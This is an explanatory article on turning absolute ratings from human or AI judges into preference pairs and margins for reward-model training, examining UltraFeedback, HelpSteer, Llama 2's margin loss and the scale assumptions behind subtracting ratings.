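# Deriving preference margins from absolute ratings by humans or AI judges

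## Ratings, comparisons and preference margins

Companies train chat assistants partly on preference data, a record of which responses to a prompt people find better. The direct way to collect it is to show a rater two responses and ask which is better. The rater's answer is called a pairwise preference. Much published preference data instead comes from absolute ratings. In datasets such as UltraFeedback and NVIDIA's HelpSteer, a person or a language model scored each response separately on a fixed scale, and anyone who wanted pairs derived them afterwards by comparing scores. Some developers also use the difference between the two scores, called a derived margin, to measure how much better the higher-scored response is.

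For example, a rater might score two responses to the prompt "Why does bread rise?" from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of each score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical set, in which a 5 is correct, clear and notably helpful, a 3 is acceptable but nothing special, and a 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. Response A explains in three clear sentences that yeast gives off carbon dioxide and that gluten traps the gas, so it gets a 5. Response B describes the yeast's role correctly but digresses a little and never explains why the gas stays in the dough, so it gets a 3.

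These numbers show roughly where each response falls on the scale described to the judge, and that A is rated higher. The derived preference is therefore A over B, which makes A the chosen response and B the rejected one. A direct comparison would also have determined which response was better, with both texts in view, but it wouldn't have shown whether either was good.

Subtracting one response's absolute rating from another's gives a preference margin, so ratings of 5 and 3 give a margin of 2. This assumes that the rater applied the same standard to both responses, perhaps hours apart, and that a gap of 2 represents the same strength of preference at the top of the scale as at the bottom. It also assumes that the scale is fine enough to record any difference the rater would notice when comparing the responses side by side. This last assumption fails easily. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues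 (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable, in which case the derived margin is 0.

The rater may also be an AI judge, a language model prompted to evaluate responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judges that pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, and judges that grade a single answer. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The paper warns that single grades might miss subtle differences between answers, and that they would probably shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed.

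### From preferences to rewards

A model in training keeps producing responses that no rater has seen, so developers train a reward model to predict how much raters would prefer each one. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, called the reward. Developers use the reward to pick the best of several candidate responses, or as the quantity that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase. They usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number.

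The training data contain no such numbers, only labels of the form "A beat B". The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, supplies the link. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt has a reward $r(y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

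The log-odds of preferring response A to response B equal the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 7 alone does not indicate whether a response is good.

Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For each pair this means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

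With a reward gap of 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. With a gap of 2, it is 1/(1 + 0.14), or about 0.88.

| Reward gap | Probability of preferring the chosen response | Odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 to 1 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 | 0.05 |

The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but more and more slowly, so training adjusts the reward model most on pairs it still ranks incorrectly.

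This plain loss doesn't take into account how strongly a rater prefers a response, so labels for clear wins and close calls enter it in the same form. The reward model can still learn different gaps for different kinds of pair, because raters disagree about close calls. If 73% of the labels for some kind of pair go one way, the best-fitting gap is 1. The gap in the Bradley–Terry model therefore reflects how *consistently* raters prefer one response rather than how *much* better they think it is. For example, if two copies of an essay differ only by a single typo, nearly every careful rater would pick the clean copy, which implies a large reward gap. Yet the same raters would call it slightly better and might well give both copies a 5.

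Treating a rating gap of 2 as a reward gap of 2 assumes that one rating point equals one unit of reward. This implies that raters prefer responses rated 5 to responses rated 3 about 88% of the time, 5s to 4s about 73% of the time, and 5s to 1s about 98% of the time. Those figures may be right for some dataset, but they don't follow from the wording of a five-point scale.

### Ordinal and interval scales

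The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal from interval scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers has meaning, while on an interval scale equal gaps stand for equal differences. Celsius temperature is an interval scale because going from 15 to 25 degrees is the same rise as going from 17 to 27. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the standard example of an ordinal scale, Mohs hardness. Its numbers from 1 to 10 record which minerals a substance can scratch, but a step from one number to the next is not a fixed amount of hardness.

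If ratings are only ordinal, we may relabel them in any way that keeps the order, for example by replacing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 6, 7, 8. Every derived preference stays the same, because whatever was higher is still higher, but the margins can change. Under the old labels, 5 against 3 and 3 against 1 both gave a margin of 2. Under the new ones, the first pair still gives 2 but the second gives 5. The new labels would better describe the views of a rater who cares a great deal about whether an answer is acceptable and only mildly about whether it is excellent. Ordinal ratings give no reason to choose between the two sets of labels, so a derived margin needs an interval scale, while a derived preference does not.

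Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, make the same complaint about averaging ratings of generated text. In economic terms, averaging treats ordinal utility, where only the ranking matters, as cardinal utility, where the size of a difference matters too. They cite a survey by Amidei and colleagues, which found that 31 of 38 papers treated their rating scales as interval scales and that only one of the 38 justified doing so. Subtracting ratings also assumes equal steps between points on the scale, so the complaint applies to margins too.

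Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that careful wording can steer raters toward equal steps between ratings, but that nobody can verify whether a rater perceived the steps as equal. They seem right about perception but too pessimistic about margins. Direct comparisons of the same responses can show whether pairs rated 5 and 3 produce preferences as strong or as consistent as pairs rated 3 and 1, regardless of how raters perceived the scale.

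*All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others* recounts how the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed an intermediate "ordered metric" scale, on which one can rank gaps by size without being able to measure them. Some uses of a margin need little more than such a ranking. For example, a developer who keeps only the pairs with the widest rating gaps needs wider gaps to mean stronger preferences, but doesn't need to know how much stronger. Using the margin itself in a training loss also relies on the size of every step on the rating scale.

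### Asking raters for the strength

The alternative is to have raters say how strong their preference is while looking at both responses. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, used this method. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then labelled their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way.

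Other scales differ mainly in how they treat ties. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version, from early work at Anthropic, with no middle option. Wang and colleagues used three strengths in each direction (slightly better, better, much better) and left out the tie to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Records of these scales are easy to mistake for ratings. An integer from 1 to 5 may be a grade for one response or a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and readers can tell which only from the dataset's documentation.

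Stated strength does seem to be informative. On Meta's held-out helpfulness data, its helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the rest. The annotators also agreed with one another more often on the more distinct pairs, so intensity and consistency mostly rose together in Meta's data, unlike in the typo example.

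Stated strength removes the need to subtract one separate judgment from another, but it is still an ordinal scale. To use the labels in a loss, Meta had to turn them into numbers, and it tried two sets: 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0. Both have equal steps, three times as large in the first set as in the second, and the wording of the labels gives no reason to prefer either. Judging by the accuracies above, equal steps may be wrong. Converted to log-odds, the step from "better" to "significantly better" is about 0.7, and each of the two lower steps is under 0.3. These are a reward model's accuracies, so they are at best a rough guide to how far apart the responses seemed to people.

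Margins calculated from ratings are easy to confuse with margins based on stated strength of preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the margin in Meta's loss by subtracting a rejected response's rating of 2 from a chosen response's rating of 5, which gives 3. Meta had no ratings to subtract and based its margins on how strongly annotators said they preferred the chosen response.

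### Why people use ratings anyway

The ratings often already exist. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes one influential OpenAI project in which labelers scored each response from 1 to 5 and then ranked the whole group. Developers commonly reduce such data to chosen and rejected responses and discard the score difference, so using it seems to add information at no extra cost. Collecting new human comparisons, by contrast, can cost a team hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

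Ratings also take fewer judgments than comparisons when each prompt has many responses. Rating $N$ responses takes $N$ judgments, while comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$. The difference is small for four responses (4 judgments against 6) but large for ten (10 against 45). With an AI judge, the number of comparisons can double, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes, is to run both orders and combine the results, which takes 90 calls for ten responses.

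The saving is smaller than these counts suggest, partly because not every pair has to be compared. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing a sparse subset and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which puts all the items on one scale. Pairs derived from ratings are also not independent, so with four responses, one careless rating affects three of the six pairs.

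Comparisons have the most trouble matching ratings when a developer needs an absolute threshold. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative, which may be terrible. In 35% of Meta's safety pairs both responses were unsafe, which Meta knew only because it had asked for a separate safety label. Wang and colleagues added a "neither response is valid" option to handle such cases. With ratings, a developer needs no extra label or option to keep only the pairs whose chosen response scored at least 4, or to tell a 5 against a 3 from a 3 against a 1, even though both have a margin of 2. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists grading against a rubric and educational feedback among the tasks that need calibrated absolute scores.

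These reasons to collect ratings would hold even if the gap between two ratings meant nothing. The gap indicates strength of preference only if wider gaps go with stronger or more consistent preferences when raters see both responses together. A gap of 2 must also mean about the same thing anywhere on the scale. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question, and the answer could differ by scale, rater or dataset.

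## How ratings are collected and combined into one score

GPT-4 gave every rating in UltraFeedback, which first appeared in 2023. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2024) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and randomly drew four models from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt. They wanted the four responses to differ, so the pool included both GPT-4 and much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B.

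GPT-4 then rated the responses on four attributes: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether a response acknowledges uncertainty) and helpfulness. Each attribute had its own prompt that described every score from 1 to 5. For instruction following, a 1 meant the response was irrelevant, a 4 meant it followed the instructions with minor deviations, and a 5 meant it met every requirement. GPT-4 received all four responses in one call and had to give a rationale for each score.

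In one published example, a user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a short answer from Falcon-40B-Instruct, a 4 to its own answer, and 5s to two longer answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. Its rationale for the 4 was that the answer could have provided more detail. The four answers form six pairs, whose instruction-following ratings differ by 0, 1 or 2 points.

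In a separate call, GPT-4 saw a single response, acted as a teacher giving feedback, and wrote a critique followed by an overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt described only the ends of the scale, with 1 as worst and 10 as best.

UltraFeedback's attribute scores run from 1 to 5 and its overall score from 1 to 10, which is why some sources give it a five-point scale and others a ten-point one. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, reuses the overall-score prompt, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) turns the overall score into binary labels. Averaging the four attribute scores gives a third number, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. A gap of 1 is a quarter of an attribute score's range but only a ninth of the overall score's, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing which score it came from.

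### Scoring responses together or separately

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the mean of the four attribute scores and another on the overall score, then compared how often each picked the response that people had preferred. Both models started from LLaMA2-13B and also trained on the same three outside preference datasets.

| Test set | Mean of attribute scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
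| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Average | 71.0% | 69.9% |

About three quarters of the difference in the average comes from WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. It is also the only one of the four test sets whose data the reward models had not trained on. The other three supplied about 410,000 of the 750,000 training pairs, so training on similar human preferences could help both models on those tests. WebGPT is therefore the best evidence of the quality of UltraFeedback's own scores, although it is only one test set.

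The paper offers two explanations. Scoring attributes separately may be more precise than combining them in one number, and scoring four responses together may keep GPT-4 from applying a different standard to each. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both things at once. The overall score also had more scale points, no descriptions of the intermediate levels, and a prompt that asked GPT-4 to look for weaknesses. The comparison therefore favours UltraFeedback's attribute scoring method as a whole, but it doesn't establish that joint scoring helped.

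Joint scoring should still help with margins, because a rater can more easily apply the same standard to two responses when seeing them together. But it also makes the ratings less absolute. A middling response might get a 4 next to three poor ones and a 3 next to three excellent ones. This needn't distort the gaps within a prompt, but it makes ratings harder to compare across prompts, so absolute thresholds become less reliable. Scoring several responses in one call may also introduce position bias.

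### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's datasets used human raters. For the first, *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 10,459 prompts and generated four responses to each with a single 43-billion-parameter model. About 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each response had one annotator, who rated it independently of the other responses to the same prompt. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

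*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept its predecessor's attributes and scale but changed most of the procedure. Each of the 10,681 prompts in the final dataset has two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA models of several generations and sizes. Annotators rated the two responses one after the other. Three annotators rated each response at first, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed most to get the response's score on each attribute. If the helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped the prompt.

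HelpSteer2 had annotators rate the two responses in sequence because early analysis suggested that this helped them calibrate their scores better, so that a much better response would get a much higher helpfulness rating. The gap between the two ratings was therefore meant to reflect strength of preference, whereas HelpSteer's raters had no reason to think about gaps.

The newer data trained better reward models. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on HelpSteer. The prompts, responses, number of annotators and filtering had all changed too, so we can't tell from this result how much sequential rating contributed.

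Both papers report how the scores were distributed:

| Attribute (0–4) | HelpSteer mean (SD) | HelpSteer2 mean (SD) | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 (0.99) | 2.96 (1.27) | 0.85 / 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 (0.77) | 3.64 (0.65) | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 (0.82) | 1.70 (0.70) | 0.24 / 0.18 |
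| Verbosity | 1.53 (0.93) | 2.00 (0.76) | 0.26 / 0.06 |

Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room for one response to outscore another. Helpfulness ratings spread out more in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, probably in part because the responses came from many models instead of one. The typical gap between two responses' ratings therefore depends on which responses a team collects and how its raters use the scale. The UltraFeedback paper gives only each model's average score on each attribute.

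### A more recent pipeline

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the UltraFeedback procedure with newer models. Thirty open-weight models, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt, and an algorithm picks two of the responses for labelling. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, rates the same four attributes from 1 to 5, and the response with the higher mean is labelled as chosen. The judge scores each response separately, whereas GPT-4 in the original scored them jointly, as Cui and colleagues had recommended.

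It also drops the rationale. The judge must answer with a single digit, and the pipeline looks at the probability $p_k$ that the judge assigns to each digit $k$ from 1 to 5. The attribute score is the expected value,

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k .$$

For example, if the judge puts 60% probability on 5, 30% on 4 and 10% on 3 for one response, that response scores 4.5. If it puts 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 for another, that one scores 4.9. With whole-number scores, both responses would most likely get a 5.

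Melikidze and colleagues tested this on 60,829 pairs. Whole-number scores left 14.7% of the pairs tied, while expected scores left none. The share of pairs in which the judge scored the preferred response strictly higher rose only from 75.4% to 76.7%. With no ties left, the share ranked wrongly must have risen from about 10% to about 23%. Breaking the ties seems to have produced far more wrong rankings than right ones, which suggests that the small gaps it created are unreliable. Other tests were more favourable. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the pipeline averaged 0.744 with expected scores, compared with 0.698 when it took the most probable digit.

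When the judge reasoned before scoring, it put all its probability on one digit for every attribute of both responses in 88.4% of the prompts. This brought back ties, and the share of preferred responses with the higher score fell to 73.5%. Reasoning also slowed scoring from about 12,000 samples an hour to 800.

### Combining the attributes

A training pair needs a single winner, so someone has to turn several attribute scores into one number. If $a_k(y)$ is the score of response $y$ on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, a weighted sum gives the margin

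$$m = \sum_k w_k \big(a_k(A) - a_k(B)\big).$$

Cui and colleagues averaged the four attribute scores with equal weights, so a response that gains a point of helpfulness and loses a point of honesty keeps the same score. Averaging therefore treats a point of honesty as worth exactly a point of helpfulness. This is a substantial claim about what people value, and nobody measured it. GPT-4 rated each attribute against a separate set of descriptions, and nothing in that procedure makes a step on one scale as important as a step on another.

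Suppose a user asks for the birth date of an obscure medieval poet. Response A gives an exact date and a confident biography. Response B gives a range of years and admits that the records are thin, but offers little else. A judge might rate them as follows:

| | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Response B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

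The winner and the margin now depend on the weights:

| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 4.25 | 4.00 | A wins by 0.25 |
| Honesty counts double | 4.00 | 4.20 | B wins by 0.20 |
| Helpfulness alone | 5.00 | 3.00 | A wins by 2.00 |

With equal weights, the margin is tiny even though the two responses are very different. A margin of 0.25 could also come from two responses that match on three attributes and differ by one point on the fourth. Most people would probably call that second pair nearly equal, but they could feel strongly for or against the poet. Averaging lets large differences cancel, so a small combined margin is weak evidence that a rater would find the responses close.

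Averaging also sets no minimum for any attribute. A response rated 1 for truthfulness and 5 for the other three attributes has a mean of 4, which is higher than the 3.75 of a truthful response with three 4s and a 3. Judges don't rate the attributes independently, either. Melikidze and colleagues removed an instruction that had made some of UltraFeedback's models state their confidence as a percentage, because a judge might mark a response down for expressing doubt. A response that expressed doubt could therefore gain a point for honesty and lose one for another attribute.

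For HelpSteer's attributes, an equal-weight mean makes even less sense, because complexity and verbosity describe style, and neither high nor low scores on them are inherently better. In an example from HelpSteer2's annotation guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 0 for complexity and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence saying the same thing gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. "No" scores 1 point higher on helpfulness, but the full sentence scores 0.4 higher on the mean of all five attributes, only because it is longer and uses slightly harder words.

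The HelpSteer2 team avoided this with a weighted sum, which it called goodness:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

The scores here were predicted by a reward model, but the formula works the same way on human ratings. "No" gets 7.6 and the sentence gets 6.95, a margin of 0.65. The weights add up to 1.9, so dividing both scores by 1.9 puts them back on the 0–4 scale and shrinks the margin to 0.34. Rescaling the weights this way changes the size of every margin without changing which response wins.

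Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. When they searched for weights on all five attributes, verbosity got a negative weight. Fitting weights to comparisons is better than assuming they are equal, because the comparisons give some evidence of how people trade one quality against another. But the weights suit that benchmark's prompts and preferences, and a developer building a medical assistant might reasonably want different ones.

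The written weights also don't always reflect how much each attribute affects the combined score. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so adding both counts much the same judgment twice. Coherence has about a quarter of the total weight in the goodness formula, but its scores vary only about half as much as those for helpfulness and correctness, so it will determine which response scores higher in fewer pairs than its weight suggests.

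The simplest rule is to use the helpfulness rating alone. The HelpSteer2 team did this when it built preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* does the same with HelpSteer. HelpSteer2's guidelines define helpfulness as an overall quality rating, so the annotator has already weighed the response's qualities. Annotators can weigh these differently for a legal question and a bedtime story, which a fixed formula can't do, but the weights they use aren't visible. Some of this information can be recovered from a regression in the HelpSteer paper, which found that the other four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness.

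### Re-scoring UltraFeedback's labels

Once a dataset contains only chosen and rejected responses, users can no longer see how the labels traded one quality against another. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, looked for signs of such a trade-off. It used existing reward models to re-score 500 random pairs from a binarized version of UltraFeedback, with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

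Two general-purpose scorers, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, mostly reproduced the original order, agreeing with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels respectively. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM as predicting 19 attributes, each of which can be used alone. When the researchers used only its safety score, agreement fell to 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). They conclude that the labels are consistent with a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality.

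The Skywork result is the more convincing of the first two because, of the two general scorers, the study describes only Skywork as trained without UltraFeedback. The result suggests that the labels reflect qualities also preferred in other general-purpose preference data. But Skywork disagrees with about a quarter of the labels, and the agreement rate can't show which is right when they differ.

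The safety result shows that a scorer with a different standard doesn't reproduce the labels. It doesn't show that UltraFeedback's labels rank the more dangerous response higher in 55% of pairs. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add safety conversations to the dataset, so many of its prompts probably raise no safety issue. On a question about vitamin D or Python syntax, a safety score may reflect little more than tone, and its agreement with the labels should be close to chance. With 500 pairs, sampling error means the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 41% to just under 50%. A better test would use only pairs in which one response is clearly safer and the other clearly more helpful, and count how often each kind wins.

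The result may also have little to do with averaging. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the binarized dataset takes the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one. If the 500 pairs came from that version, GPT-4 made any trade-off between helpfulness and safety when it gave each response a single score from 1 to 10. Changing the weights on the four attributes would then not change the labels. A developer who wanted a different trade-off would have to rebuild the labels from the attribute scores, which do not include one for safety.

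## How scores become pairs, margins and a training loss

Once every response has a single score, a developer has to decide which responses to pair. Suppose responses A, B, C and D to the same prompt have mean attribute scores of 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 and 2.5. The developer could use all six possible pairs, pair only the best response with the worst, or pair the best with one of the other three at random.

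| Pairing rule | Pairs (chosen–rejected) | Margins | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D | 0.5, 1.0, 2.5, 0.5, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Best against worst | A–D | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| Best against a random other | A–B, A–C or A–D | 0.5, 1.0 or 2.5 | 1.33 |

The average margin nearly doubles if the developer pairs the best with the worst, even though the scores from GPT-4 or the human raters are the same. (The two averages of 1.33 match by coincidence; if B had scored 4.25, they would be 1.29 and 1.42.) Picking the extremes also tends to overstate the real difference, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

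The rules also differ in what a reward model can learn from the prompt. Under best-against-worst, B and C never enter the training data. Under best-against-random, B can appear only as a rejected response, even though it outscored both C and D. Using all pairs keeps the comparisons that these rules drop, but each response then appears three times and each prompt six times, so the model can more easily overfit to particular prompts. To limit this, Cui and colleagues sampled at most five pairs per post from two of the outside datasets they mixed with UltraFeedback.

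Hugging Face used the random rule to train Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) explain that they didn't always reject the lowest-scored response because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder training task. This choice doesn't arise with datasets like HelpSteer2, which have only two responses per prompt.

### What happens to ties

Now suppose B had also scored 5.0. The scores then give no preference between A and B. A developer using all pairs can drop that pair and keep the other five. With the random rule, the result depends on the exact wording. Tunstall and colleagues describe the rejected response in one place as a random lower-scoring response, and in another as one of the remaining three at random. These descriptions are equivalent unless there is a tie for the top score. If the code draws from all three remaining responses, it pairs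 A with B a third of the time. The "chosen" label then depends on something arbitrary, such as which response came first in the file, and the margin is 0.

Cui and colleagues built 340,025 training pairs from UltraFeedback. Six pairs for each of the 63,967 prompts would make 383,802, so 43,777 (11.4%) are missing. Their description of the training data doesn't explain why, but tied scores are an obvious possible reason. On the dataset's web page, they say researchers could construct about 340,000 pairs, which sounds more like a limit set by the scores than a random sample. But they may have excluded pairs for other reasons too, so 11.4% isn't a measured tie rate.

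### Two binarized versions of UltraFeedback

Many developers download a binarized version of UltraFeedback, with one pair per prompt, instead of building pairs themselves. Hugging Face's version, made for Zephyr, is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, describes it as having 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. That is less than a fifth of the number of pairs Cui and colleagues built from the same ratings.

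Sources disagree about which score Hugging Face used. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the response with the highest mean score, but Argilla, a data annotation company, says that they used GPT-4's overall score. Argilla is probably right. When its staff rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four attribute scores, the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. That is hard to explain if the original pairs already used the same mean. Argilla also reports that the Hugging Face team, once told of the problem, ran an extra experiment to check the new approach, which would have made little sense if the team had already been using it.

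Argilla rejected the overall score because some scores were clearly wrong. When its staff sorted the chosen responses by score, they found responses with a perfect 10 whose written critiques were highly negative. They first identified hundreds of such cases, later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, and reported it to UltraFeedback's developers. Using the mean gave Argilla usable pairs while the dataset was being repaired. Argilla did not settle whether the mean or the overall score would work better after the repair.

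The faulty 10s can't account for most of the changed labels. Even if each of the 2,000 examples came from a different prompt, they would affect only about 3% of prompts, while the labels changed for 50%. In most of the other cases, either GPT-4's attribute scores and overall score were highest for different responses among the four, or several responses tied for first and the two versions broke the tie differently. The choice of score therefore changes which responses a model learns to imitate as well as the size of the margins.

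Argilla then trained Notus-7B with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, and Zephyr scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older model, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. Tunstall and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 1 percentage point for Zephyr's AlpacaEval result, so neither test clearly shows which model is better. Replacing half of the chosen responses made surprisingly little difference, possibly because many of the replaced responses were nearly as good as their replacements.

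Hugging Face's collection page *preference datasets for dpo* lists a cleaned version of Argilla's dataset that leaves out prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that developers also use to test the trained models. Another version pairs the chosen response with every other response instead of a random one. For the example prompt, this gives the pairs A–B, A–C and A–D, which is three times as much data as the random rule gives, with the same average margin.

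### UltraRM's margin loss

A binarized dataset needs only the direction of each preference, and a reward model can train on it with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Cui and colleagues also used the size of the gap. They trained UltraRM, their reward model, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big),$$

where $m$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' scores. A margin of 0 gives the plain loss. With a margin of 1, the reward model needs a reward gap of 2 to get the loss that a gap of 1 would otherwise give.

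Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM on several datasets with different scales. To keep the mismatch from making training unstable, they normalized the margins to be above 0 and at most 1. If they did this by dividing by the largest possible gap, which is 4 for mean scores between 1 and 5, the margin between A and B would shrink from 0.5 to 0.125, and that between A and D from 2.5 to 0.625. A tied pair would have a margin of 0, which is outside the normalized range, and this is perhaps the paper's best hint that ties were among the missing pairs.

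UltraFeedback sets the margin to 0 for datasets that contain only rankings. One of these is Anthropic Helpful, a set of human comparisons whose 118,263 pairs make up about 16% of UltraRM's training data. A zero here means that nobody recorded how strong the preference was, but the loss treats it the same as a very weak preference. An annotator's emphatic choice between two responses therefore has the same margin as a near-tie.

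The margin term comes from *Llama 2*. Meta added it so that its reward model would score responses further apart when annotators considered them more different. Cui and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the preference strengths stated by Meta's annotators with differences between ratings. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished with scale.

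*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) writes the term as $\alpha m$, which usefully separates two decisions. The ratings determine the margin $m$, while the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how many units of reward correspond to one rating point. Dividing every margin by 4 is the same as setting $\alpha$ to 0.25, and a rater's scores don't show whether 0.25 is right.

### How a margin changes the best-fitting reward gap

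Under the plain loss, the best-fitting reward gap equals the log-odds of the raters' preference. A margin breaks this link. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B, the other 25% prefer B, and every label carries the same margin $m$. If the reward gap is $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$, the average loss is

$$L(\Delta) = -0.75 \log \sigma(\Delta - m) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-\Delta - m).$$

The second term covers the raters who preferred B, for whom B is the chosen response. At the minimum, the pull in one direction equals the pull in the other, so

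$$0.75\,\sigma(m - \Delta) = 0.25\,\sigma(m + \Delta).$$

Writing $x$ for $e^{\Delta}$ turns this into the quadratic $x^2 - 2e^{m}x - 3 = 0$, whose positive solution gives

$$\Delta = \log\!\Big(e^{m} + \sqrt{e^{2m} + 3}\Big).$$

With no margin, the best gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% preference for A. A margin of 1 raises the best gap to about 1.78, and a margin of 3 raises it to about 3.7. If we still read the gap as log-odds, these correspond to preferences of 86% and 98%, even though the raters' preferences are the same in all three cases.

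If raters split evenly, the best gap is 0 whatever the margin, so the margin exaggerates a majority preference but doesn't create one. This assumes the margin is the same for both groups of raters. Those who preferred A might have seen a larger difference than those who preferred B, which would move the best gap further towards A.

A dataset derived from ratings usually has only one label per pair, so there is no percentage of raters to use. On a single pair, both the plain loss and the margin loss keep falling as the reward gap grows, without reaching a minimum. In practice, conflicting labels across many similar pairs limit the gap, because the reward model has to give sensible scores to all of them. The 75% in the calculation then stands for the share of similar pairs in which the response with a certain quality wins.

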